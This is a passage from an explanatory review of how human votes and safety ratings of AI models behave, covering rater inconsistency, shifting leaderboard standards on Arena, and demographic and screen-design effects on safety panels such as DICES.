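Longer answers had no advantage in Prolific's data. The odds ratio for verbosity was 0.96 with model strength held fixed, compared with 1.28 for length on Arena in 2024 and 1.08 on Compar:IA. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Arena and Compar:IA counted tokens, while Prolific had an AI model score verbosity, and that score may partly reflect padding. Prolific's participants were also paid, and they compared whole conversations. Answers may also have become long enough since 2024 that extra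 length matters less, which would fit Compar:IA's finding that length mattered most among short answers. It is too early to conclude that voters no longer favor long answers, but a length correction that suited Arena in 2024 may well be wrong for another site or year.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Predictions of votes may also fail because some voters have no settled preference to predict. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" is an option.

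Other researchers found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. People may choose A over B when they compare them directly, yet give B the higher score when they rate each separately. They also respond differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". The political scientist John Zaller described an opinion as a sample from the many considerations in a person's mind, so a different reminder can produce a different answer.

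*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the ratings that developers use to train AI models. It divides responses into four types.

| Response | What lies behind it | Sign in the data | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | Very different answers to the same item on different occasions | Exclude it or give it less weight |
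| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or answers carelessly | Ratings that suggest confusion about the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real taste or value | Similar answers across occasions and wordings | Use it |

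Researchers can check for measurement error by repeating items, rewording them, changing the order of the answers, and including several items about the same value. None of these checks can detect raters who each interpret the question consistently but differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Both could give stable answers, but those answers would measure different things. To detect this, researchers would need to interview the raters or compare patterns of answers between groups.

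Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people scored consistently in PRISM, the collection of conversations with participants born in 75 countries. They found 683 pairs in which one person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 cases the prompt, model and answer were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

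The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so these counts don't show how common each type is. The researchers also used the content of the exchange to classify the cases, so the finding that all inconsistent scores for generic content were non-attitudes is partly true by definition.

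In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, people rated pairs of prompts that said the same thing in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters are more lenient, their errors don't cancel out. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency could be mechanical, however, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

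The researchers argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than judging an abstract value, so the problem is probably smaller in most leaderboard votes than in scores for political or harmful content.

Arena's visitors can also call a tie or skip the vote if they have no preference, but they may not all use these options in the same way. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers and kept the verdicts of five. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well. Much of the disagreement between voters may therefore be about how large a difference has to be before they pick a winner.

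### Asking the same person twice

Prolific's programs failed to predict a third of votes. Those votes might reflect stable preferences that the programs can't detect, or people might choose differently on another day. A test-retest study, in which the same people judge the same answers again after a delay, would help distinguish these explanations. Prolific plans to run one.

Its possible results are easy to interpret under a simple model. Suppose each vote has the same chance e of going against the voter's stable preference, independently on each occasion. Two votes then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

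agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Even a program with complete data on everyone's stable preferences would correctly predict only a share 1 − e of the votes. If 66% were the best any program could do, e would be 34% and people would repeat their choice only 55% of the time. If all the inconsistency instead came from comparisons in which people were completely indifferent, the same 66% limit would mean that they repeated 66% of their choices. Agreement of 90% would rule out that limit in both cases and show that the programs were failing to predict many votes that could be predicted.

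*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated preference judgements in this way on a small scale. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

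If the 32% of answers that changed were all reversals, the formula puts e at 20%. A true preference of 60% would then appear as 56%, and a lead of 70 Elo points as 42. The best possible program would be right between 68% and 80% of the time, depending on how evenly the inconsistency was spread, so Prolific's 66% might be close to the limit or well below it. But participants could also answer "about the same", and a change to that answer would have counted as disagreement, so reversals may have been rarer. The 68% agreement rate also has a margin of about 11 points from sampling error alone. The researchers had picked pairs that differed in their use of personal information, and such pairs may be unusually hard to judge.

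People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and no score changed by more than one point when they saw the pair again in reverse order. But similarity may be easier to judge than preference, and a one-point change is smaller than a switched vote.

Votes can produce a stable overall result even when individual voters are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures where people prefer to see advertisements in AI answers, repeatedly split its votes into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was about 0.97 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, so random inconsistency had mostly averaged out. A shared bias, such as a preference for cheerful or confident answers, would not average out, because it would appear in both halves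 and make them agree even more closely.

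## Why scores and verdicts change over time

A model's score may fall between two dates because the model got worse or because the voters changed. Pollsters face the same problem. In mid-September 2012, President Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points. After their first debate on October 3, Romney led in nine of the next week's twelve polls, and commentators concluded that he had won over many of Obama's supporters.

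### A swing in which few people changed their minds

Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016) that most of the apparent swing between Obama and Romney came from changes in who answered the polls. Obama led by nine points in the Pew Research Center's September survey and tied with Romney in early October. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, so either people's memories had changed or different people had answered.

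To find out which, the researchers needed to follow the same people. They ran a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform and asked people on their first visit about their age, sex, education, party, ideology and 2008 vote. They analysed the answers of 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the debate and who completed about four interviews each. The panel was 93% male and mostly under 30, so the researchers had to weight the answers heavily.

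Weighted by age, sex, race, education and state, the responses showed Obama's support falling six points in the four days after the debate, much as the public polls had. Adding weights for party, ideology and 2008 vote shrank the fall to between two and three points, because these weights corrected for Democrats becoming less willing to take part. Among people who answered both the week before and the week after the debate, an estimated 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% switched the other way.

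A separate panel supports this reading. The research organization RAND paid 3,666 people to answer every week, and about 80% did, so changes in mood had little effect on who took part. Obama's support in that panel never fell below 51%, while in Pew's polls his share of those who backed either candidate fell from 55% to 48%. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) describes a similar pattern four years later, when each party's supporters answered more surveys after their own convention.

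A poll's result can shift even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a pollster calls 10,000 people, of whom 5,200 support candidate A and 4,800 support candidate B. Before a debate, 10% of each group answer, so A has 520 of 1,000 responses, or 52%. A then does badly in the debate. Nobody switches, but only 9% of A's supporters now answer, compared with 11% of B's. The next poll has 468 supporters of A and 528 of B, so A's share falls to 47%. A pollster who had recorded everyone's preference before the debate could see that no individual had changed and weight the answers to restore the 52%.

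Arena has no such record of its visitors. If a popular release attracts people who like short answers, long-winded models will lose votes even though nobody's taste has changed.

### Five sources of change

A leaderboard score can change for more reasons than a poll result can, because the models, prompts and opponents can change as well as the voters.

| What changed | Example | Data that would isolate it |
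|---|---|---|
| The model | A company updates the model behind an unchanged name | Old and new answers to the same prompts, judged by the same people in the same week |
| The voters | A news story brings many programmers to the site | Votes from people who took part at both dates, or voters' traits recorded at the start |
| The voters' standards | An answer that pleased people in 2023 disappoints them in 2024 | The same people's ratings of the same saved answers at both dates |
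| The prompts | Visitors ask for more computer code | The same prompts at both dates, or separate results for each kind of prompt |
| The opponents | New models join the site | Scores recalculated from votes against the same opponents |

For any two models, the share of votes for model A is an average over groups of voters and prompts:

share for A = sum over groups of (group's share of the votes × share of the group's votes that go to A)

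An overall score can change because the mix of voters or prompts changes, or because changes in the models or in people's standards alter the results within each group of voters or prompts. For example, model A might win 60% of votes against a rival on coding prompts and 45% on writing prompts. If coding prompts rise from 20% to 40% of the total, A's overall share rises from 48% to 51% and A overtakes its rival. Separate results for coding and writing would show that A's share had not changed on either.

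A model's opponents affect its score when the site converts votes into scores, because a single score has to fit the model's results against all of them. A site can also change its rules, which may affect who votes, what they ask or which votes count.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

People often complain that an AI model has become worse. To test whether their standards had risen instead, Chen and colleagues studied models that had stayed the same. These were dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, and models whose internal settings, or weights, are public and fixed. After excluding 23 names that could refer to a changing model, they had 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models.

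The main measure was how often voters chose "both are bad". A simple average of all votes would mislead because Arena kept adding better models. Suppose voters reject both answers in 30% of battles between two weak models and 10% of battles between two strong ones. At first, 80% of battles involve the weak pair, so the overall rate is 26%. Later, the rate rises by five points for each pair, but only 20% of battles involve the weak pair, so the overall rate falls to 19% even though voters have become harsher towards both pairs.

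Pair fixed effects solve this problem. The regression gives every pair its own starting level and estimates a common trend from changes within pairs:

chance of "both are bad" = pair's own level + trend × months since May 2023

Within pairs, the rate averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

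Across the whole site, however, the rate hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Harsher verdicts roughly cancelled out the improvement in the models.

The order of the models was more stable. When voters picked a winner between models at least 20 Elo points apart, they chose the stronger one about two-thirds of the time. The estimated trend in this share during 2024 was 0.00 percentage points a month, and the 95% interval includes total changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. These extra votes replaced votes for a winner, and the share of ties stayed the same.

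The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and models, and then partly recovered. The average could also hide opposite changes in different pairs.

### Testing the other explanations

In the 2012 polls, most of the swing disappeared when researchers accounted for who had answered. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test by comparing each voter's votes with their own earlier ones. This comparison still showed a rise of 1.90 points a month, so new and harsher voters could not have caused all of it. The table gives the main results, with margins calculated from the study's standard errors.

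| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same pair | 1.71 ±0.35 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 ±0.25 |
| Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 ±1.33 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 ±0.25 |
| Same pair, adjusted for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 ±0.29 |
| Easy English requests with no follow-up | 1.30 ±0.33 |
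| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 ±0.39 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 ±0.31 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 ±0.94 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 ±0.61 |

The arrival test uses only each voter's first recorded vote, so experience on Arena can't explain its result. People who arrived later judged the same pair more harshly, perhaps because they had already used better AI models elsewhere. The test also can't rule out that they were a different sort of people.

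Harder prompts could have made unchanged models look worse. The log has no prompt text, so the researchers adjusted for its labels of language, content and difficulty, which barely changed the trend. Under one common assumption, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. Under a more pessimistic assumption, they would have to matter only 2.7 times as much, so the prompts remain a possible explanation for part of the rise.

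A company can also run an unchanged model with new hidden instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Such changes would often affect how much the model writes, so the researchers repeated the analysis on eight models whose answers had stayed about the same length. They also examined 56 changes to the code of the website's voting page. On average, "both are bad" votes jumped no more at the eleven largest changes than at dates chosen for comparison.

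One jump in the "both are bad" rate seems to reflect a change in voters or their requests. Around August 7, 2024, the rate rose by nearly nine points and daily battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, just as a new version of ChatGPT appeared on the site. Without that final week of data, the rate's trend was 1.56 points a month.

The study is strong evidence that voters became harder to satisfy, but it can't show why. They may have expected more or become better at noticing mistakes. A strong model in the previous battle didn't make the next verdict harsher, which suggests a gradual change in standards. The average strength of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over the period, so any other influence that grew steadily would fit the data just as well.

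The log identifies voters only by network address, so an apparent change in one voter may instead be a difference between two people using the same address. 92% of the votes were cast in 2024, and half the votes were on pairs of models that the site had compared for about two months or less, so the long-term trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping trends. The data end in August 2024, before most of Arena's growth, and standards may since have risen at a different pace or levelled off.

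### Correction by fixed reference models

If voters become harsher towards all models at about the same pace, unchanged models can serve as a reference. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in January and 23% in July. Over the same months, the rate for pairs of unchanged models that don't include this one rises by nine points. Subtracting that rise gives an adjusted July rate of 14%, so the model has improved slightly relative to the reference pairs, although its raw results look much worse.

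Chen and colleagues applied this correction to 18 unchanged models with many votes. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the models, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, and these votes still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

The correction removes any change that affects all models, whatever the cause. If visitors start asking harder questions, the adjusted rate will not show that fewer of them get a usable answer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both raw and adjusted rates. They also suggest keeping some prompts and answers fixed, because an unchanged model still receives new prompts every month.

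A model's score can also change because the reference model's performance changes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the score of Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 in its charts and measures every other score relative to it. If Mixtral does worse on new prompts and loses 20 Elo points relative to every other model, all the other models appear to gain 20 points. The gaps between those models remain correct, but a chart of any one model's score over time would falsely show that it had improved.

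Using several reference models reduces this risk. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Arena's announcements, Arena began in November 2026 to tie its scores for AI agents to a set of established models, so that a score would not fall just because the average competitor had improved. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese-English translation, also fixes the prompts and the judge. An AI judge compares each new model with the same 20 models on the same 70 prompts, making 1,400 comparisons per new model. The scores stay comparable over time, but they can't reflect changes in what people ask for.

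### Changes on Arena since 2025

Some changes on Arena have directly affected who votes. Until early 2026, people in its Discord chat community could vote on videos that others had requested. Arena then moved this voting to its website, where only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Arena also marks the scores of some new models as "preliminary" if it tested them anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough votes from after its release, when voters and prompts may be different.

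The prompts have changed as well. English made up 77% of them in the site's first months, but only slightly more than half by mid-2025. LMArena also reported more hard prompts and coding prompts, and fewer that tested instruction following or asked for creative writing. Some of the reported shift between categories occurred because the company had replaced the AI model that sorts the prompts.

Judging by the accuracy figures for the old and new sorting models, the switch would have cut the share of prompts labelled as instruction following by about half and raised the share labelled as hard by about a fifth, even if the prompts had stayed the same. It would have barely changed the share labelled as creative writing, so the fall in that category was probably real.

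A new website in May 2025 also changed the votes by letting visitors continue a conversation after voting. The next two models both received the earlier winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and one conversation produced 118 votes. Counting the later rounds lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier winning answer had come from a Gemini model.

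Rule changes can also distort the rate of "both are bad" votes. In May 2026, Arena added battles from direct chats, and these battles count only when the voter picks a winner. If voters reject both answers in 20% of ordinary battles, and a quarter of all votes come from direct chats, the overall rate drops to 15%. Someone comparing this rate with an earlier one might wrongly conclude that voters had become easier to please.

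The effect of opponents is harder to see in practice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) tested whether Arena's scores correctly predict battles between closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. These rates correspond to Elo gaps of 105 and 73 points. If a site matched the two models more often without adjusting the weights, their scores would move apart even though nobody's preferences had changed.

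When voters compared two versions of the same model, the log odds of the higher-scored version winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied. This may be because similar answers make voters focus on the few details that differ. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for such relationships between models, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. This suggests that accounting for the opponent matters more for predicting a vote between two related models than for ranking all models.

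### Absolute rates and relative order

Rising standards affect any result that depends on whether an answer is good enough, so an acceptance rate from 2023 is a poor guide to acceptance in 2024. Comparing two answers partly avoids this problem because the same person applies the same standard to both. The ranking of two unchanged models is therefore more likely to hold, though it can still change if the site attracts different voters or prompts.

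Elo gaps between models are less stable than the models' order if "both are bad" votes affect the scores. Chen and colleagues count each of these votes, and each tie, as half a win for both models in their own ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and 64% of all votes are decisive. It then leads by 75 points. If harsher standards reduce the share of decisive votes to 50%, the lead shrinks to 58 points, although people who choose a winner prefer the stronger model as often as before. If scores used only decisive votes, the lead would be 120 points in both cases.

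Arena's index of misconduct by AI agents, which uses AI models rather than people as judges, showed a similar pattern in November 2026. Releasebot records that Arena began to review whole sessions and set clearer rules for borderline cases. Most agents' measured failure rates rose, but the ranking stayed broadly the same.

Safety pass rates from human raters are probably unstable for the same reason, although Chen and colleagues did not study safety ratings. Suppose a panel passed 96% of a model's answers in 2025 and passes 93% of its successor's answers to the same prompts in 2026, so the new model looks less safe. The developer then mixes the old model's saved answers into the 2026 panel's queue, and the raters pass only 91% of them, which makes the new model safer by the 2026 panel's standard.

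## Safety rating panels

Like leaderboard voters, safety raters can be tired, inconsistent or swayed by style. Their labels are also harder to turn into a reliable result, because most answers are harmless, missing a harmful answer and flagging a harmless one have different consequences, and an answer may harm a group with few members on the panel.

### Rare harms and unequal costs

Suppose a panel judges 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 75 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers, or 198. The panel therefore reports a rate of 2.7% instead of the true 1%, and almost three-quarters of the answers it flags are harmless. If the next model gives only 50 harmful answers, the same panel reports about 2.4%, so the reported rate falls by only 13% although the true rate has halved. A 2% chance of voting for the wrong model would matter much less on a leaderboard, where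 it would turn a 60% win share into 59.6%.

The costs of the two mistakes also affect how many "unsafe" votes should be enough to fail an answer. Let p be the chance that an answer is harmful, and suppose that releasing a harmful answer costs k times as much as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × k is greater than 1 − p, which means:

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the panel should label a response unsafe when the probability p that it is unsafe is above 50%. A majority rule applies this threshold, as long as the share of "unsafe" votes is a fair estimate of p. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and one "unsafe" vote out of five is enough to label the response unsafe.

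A rare harm can still affect many people. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure reported by OpenAI that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT.

Raters have few chances to see such harms in ordinary conversations. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) analysed an earlier round of Prolific's HUMAINE study. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when judging the models overall, but in 65% when judging "Trust, Ethics & Safety". At those rates, 1,000 comparisons give about 900 decisive verdicts on overall preference and only about 350 on safety. Some of those 350 may just repeat the participant's general impression, given the halo effect in HUMAINE's ratings.

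Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that safety may be hard to judge in this setting. The setting probably explains much of the result, because participants chose their own subjects and 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Health was the most common subject, followed by sports, technology and cooking. Two models that respond very differently to someone planning self-harm may both give harmless answers about football. A tie also doesn't show whether the participant found both models safe or both unsafe. The researchers recommend specialised scenarios that give people something to judge.

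### The DICES conversations

Most panels collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to show whether different groups of people see harm differently. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more. They made two sets from 8,000 conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
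|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 | 123 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Raters' countries | United States and India | United States |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

In the smaller set, every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't be due to their seeing different material. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age and ethnicity. Of the final 104 raters, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

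Raters judged the chatbot's last reply. Some replies were mild. In one, which appears in *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models simulate human answers, the chatbot tells someone who is fine that they don't have to talk to it. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule makes raters less likely to overlook a harm, but more likely to call a harmless conversation unsafe by mistake. If a rater had a 2% chance of an accidental "yes" on each of 16 questions, and the mistakes were independent, they would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

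Of the 36,400 verdicts in the smaller set, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. Only the experts chose "unsafe" for 30% of conversations, and only the raters' majority did for 4%. The experts write rating guidelines for a living, so they may notice more problems, or they may apply a stricter policy than the public would choose.

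Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for demographic patterns among 252 raters of both sets. Their statistical model gave each rater and each conversation its own starting level and estimated the effects of age, gender, ethnicity and education. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. A panel that records only "Asian" and "woman" would average these opposite tendencies and might find no difference.

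Some of these groups are small, with 46 South Asian raters, 24 other Asian raters and 10 Indigenous raters, counting both sexes. Adding the interactions raised the share of variance explained by the measured characteristics only from 28.1% to 29.7%. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but they contradict themselves about its direction.

### How a majority vote hides a group

In one DICES conversation, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Thirty-six percent of White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

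A normal panel would have only about five people. If each has a 36% chance of saying "unsafe", at least three will say it 25% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, at least three will say it 84% of the time. The same answer would therefore usually pass with a panel of White raters (36%) and usually fail with a panel of Black raters (70%).

A harm that affects a smaller group can disappear almost completely. Suppose an answer demeans a group that makes up a tenth of the public. Within the group, 80% of people find it harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else. The overall share is:

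0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

A random panel of five has an 11% chance of failing the answer by majority vote, and 59% of such panels include nobody from the group. A larger panel makes this worse by lowering the chance that the answer fails. With 101 random raters, the answer passes almost every time, because the share who fail it will be close to 26%, well short of a majority.

If 30 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful but only 26% of raters would flag each one, random panels of five that decide by majority vote will flag three or four of them. The developer will then report a harm rate of about 0.3%. Panels of five from the affected group would flag about 28, for a rate of 2.8%. Averaging the raters' votes would help only if the developer set the threshold for harm below 26%.

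Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, simulated small panels using real ratings of AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. They then repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. For each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups, they found 24 to 28 images, about 6% of the 450 in the "bias" category, that five raters from the group would probably flag and five others would probably pass. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary collection, because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters.

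### Crowdworkers, policy raters and specialists

Trained raters don't necessarily solve the problem. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each image, and Rastogi and colleagues found that their majority verdict missed many cases of bias that the diverse raters flagged. In DICES, by contrast, the experts found more harm than the crowd. Part of the difference comes from how Rastogi and colleagues selected images. They prioritized images that only two of the five policy raters had called unsafe, then those that only one had. This favored images that the policy majority had passed, which made misses more likely.

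Specialists can disagree with one another as much as the public does. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists with shared instructions rated 360 AI answers to invented mental health prompts on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Some raters were also consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

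Bentley and colleagues found much higher agreement among six clinicians at Spring Health, the mental health company that created the test they were checking. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user. In many of the conversations, the user was at risk of suicide. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All three gave the same rating in 75% of cases.

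The two studies used different statistics and scales, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. They practised together, got feedback after every 30 conversations and worked for the same employer. This makes people apply a standard consistently, but it can't show whether the standard is right. Specific criteria may matter more than expertise. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), non-specialist raters reached substantial agreement on answers to people with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that clinicians had helped write.

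Recruiting paid crowdworkers by age, sex and ethnicity captures only some of the differences between people. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 such workers rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. The average effect can be small even when the gap on particular items is large, as in the lynching conversation.

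### How the screen changes the label

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the design of a tweet-labelling task moved the results by several points. They randomly assigned each of 917 American crowdworkers to one of five screen designs. The workers labelled 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples and labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet got three labels per design.

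| Design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which gave the lowest rates, is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. A developer who switched from it to separate rounds, with hate speech first, would see the hate speech rate rise by a quarter on the same material.

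The tweets labeled hateful also varied between designs. When the researchers took the most common of each tweet's three labels in each design and compared the results across designs, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement must come from using different people for each design, but because people were randomly assigned, the differences in overall rates are mostly due to the design.

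To see whether the effect carries over to AI systems, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to classify tweets using the labels from each design. They trained it ten times per design and tested it on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models trained on the single-screen labels performed worst on offensive language. The other models' predictions were also more similar to one another than to those of the single-screen models. The design of the rating screen could therefore affect what an automatic safety filter flags.

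An earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues cite, found a larger effect of question order. Raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second. The share marked as offensive hardly depended on the order, at 35.4% and 33.8%. When both questions appeared on one screen, raters marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive, the highest share for that question in the experiment, whereas the same design produced the lowest share in the later experiment. A developer therefore cannot correct a safety panel's results by assuming that a particular design always raises or lowers them, and would have to test the designs on its own items.

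### Fatigue, pay and instructions

Kern's experiment also showed a possible effect of fatigue. When raters labelled all their tweets for one category and then for the other, each category received fewer positive labels when it came second. The share marked offensive was 59.0% in the first round and 54.4% in the second, and for hate speech it was 33.5% and 31.8%. The researchers suggest that tired raters did poorer work in the second round. But raters who had just looked for hate speech may also have found ordinary insults mild by comparison, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

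Raters on a safety panel may have to do much more than assign 100 quick labels. The median time for a DICES conversation was two minutes, so rating all 350 at that pace would take nearly 12 hours. The researchers removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This filter removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, which changed the make-up of the panel. Homan and colleagues also checked for raters who disagreed unusually often with the others, but inspected each case before removing anyone. This check can catch careless raters, but it could also remove someone who sees a harm that others miss.

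There is less evidence on pay because none of these studies randomly varied it. Rastogi and colleagues paid a flat $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Someone who finished in 20 minutes would have earned $67.50 an hour, so a flat fee gives raters a reason to rush. The hourly wage in Kern's experiment avoids this incentive, but raters may still look for ways to save effort. Survey respondents sometimes give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, and safety raters could do the same by choosing "safe" if "unsafe" leads to more questions about the type of harm.

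Instructions can change how much groups of raters appear to disagree. Raters in the image study answered both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" For harm to themselves, a random Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher score than a random White rater. For harm to others, the probability was 53%. The gap between women and men also shrank. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a related study of image ratings, found that raters gave higher scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves, and that this difference was larger among men and White raters. Guidelines that tell raters to judge on behalf of the public may therefore increase agreement because raters are guessing at one another's reactions.

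### A model of why raters disagree

When two raters label an answer differently, one may have made a mistake, or they may have different standards. Chew and colleagues developed a statistical model to help distinguish these cases. Its basic version assumes that every item has one right label, and divides the errors into three parts:

error = item difficulty + rater's stable tendency + passing noise

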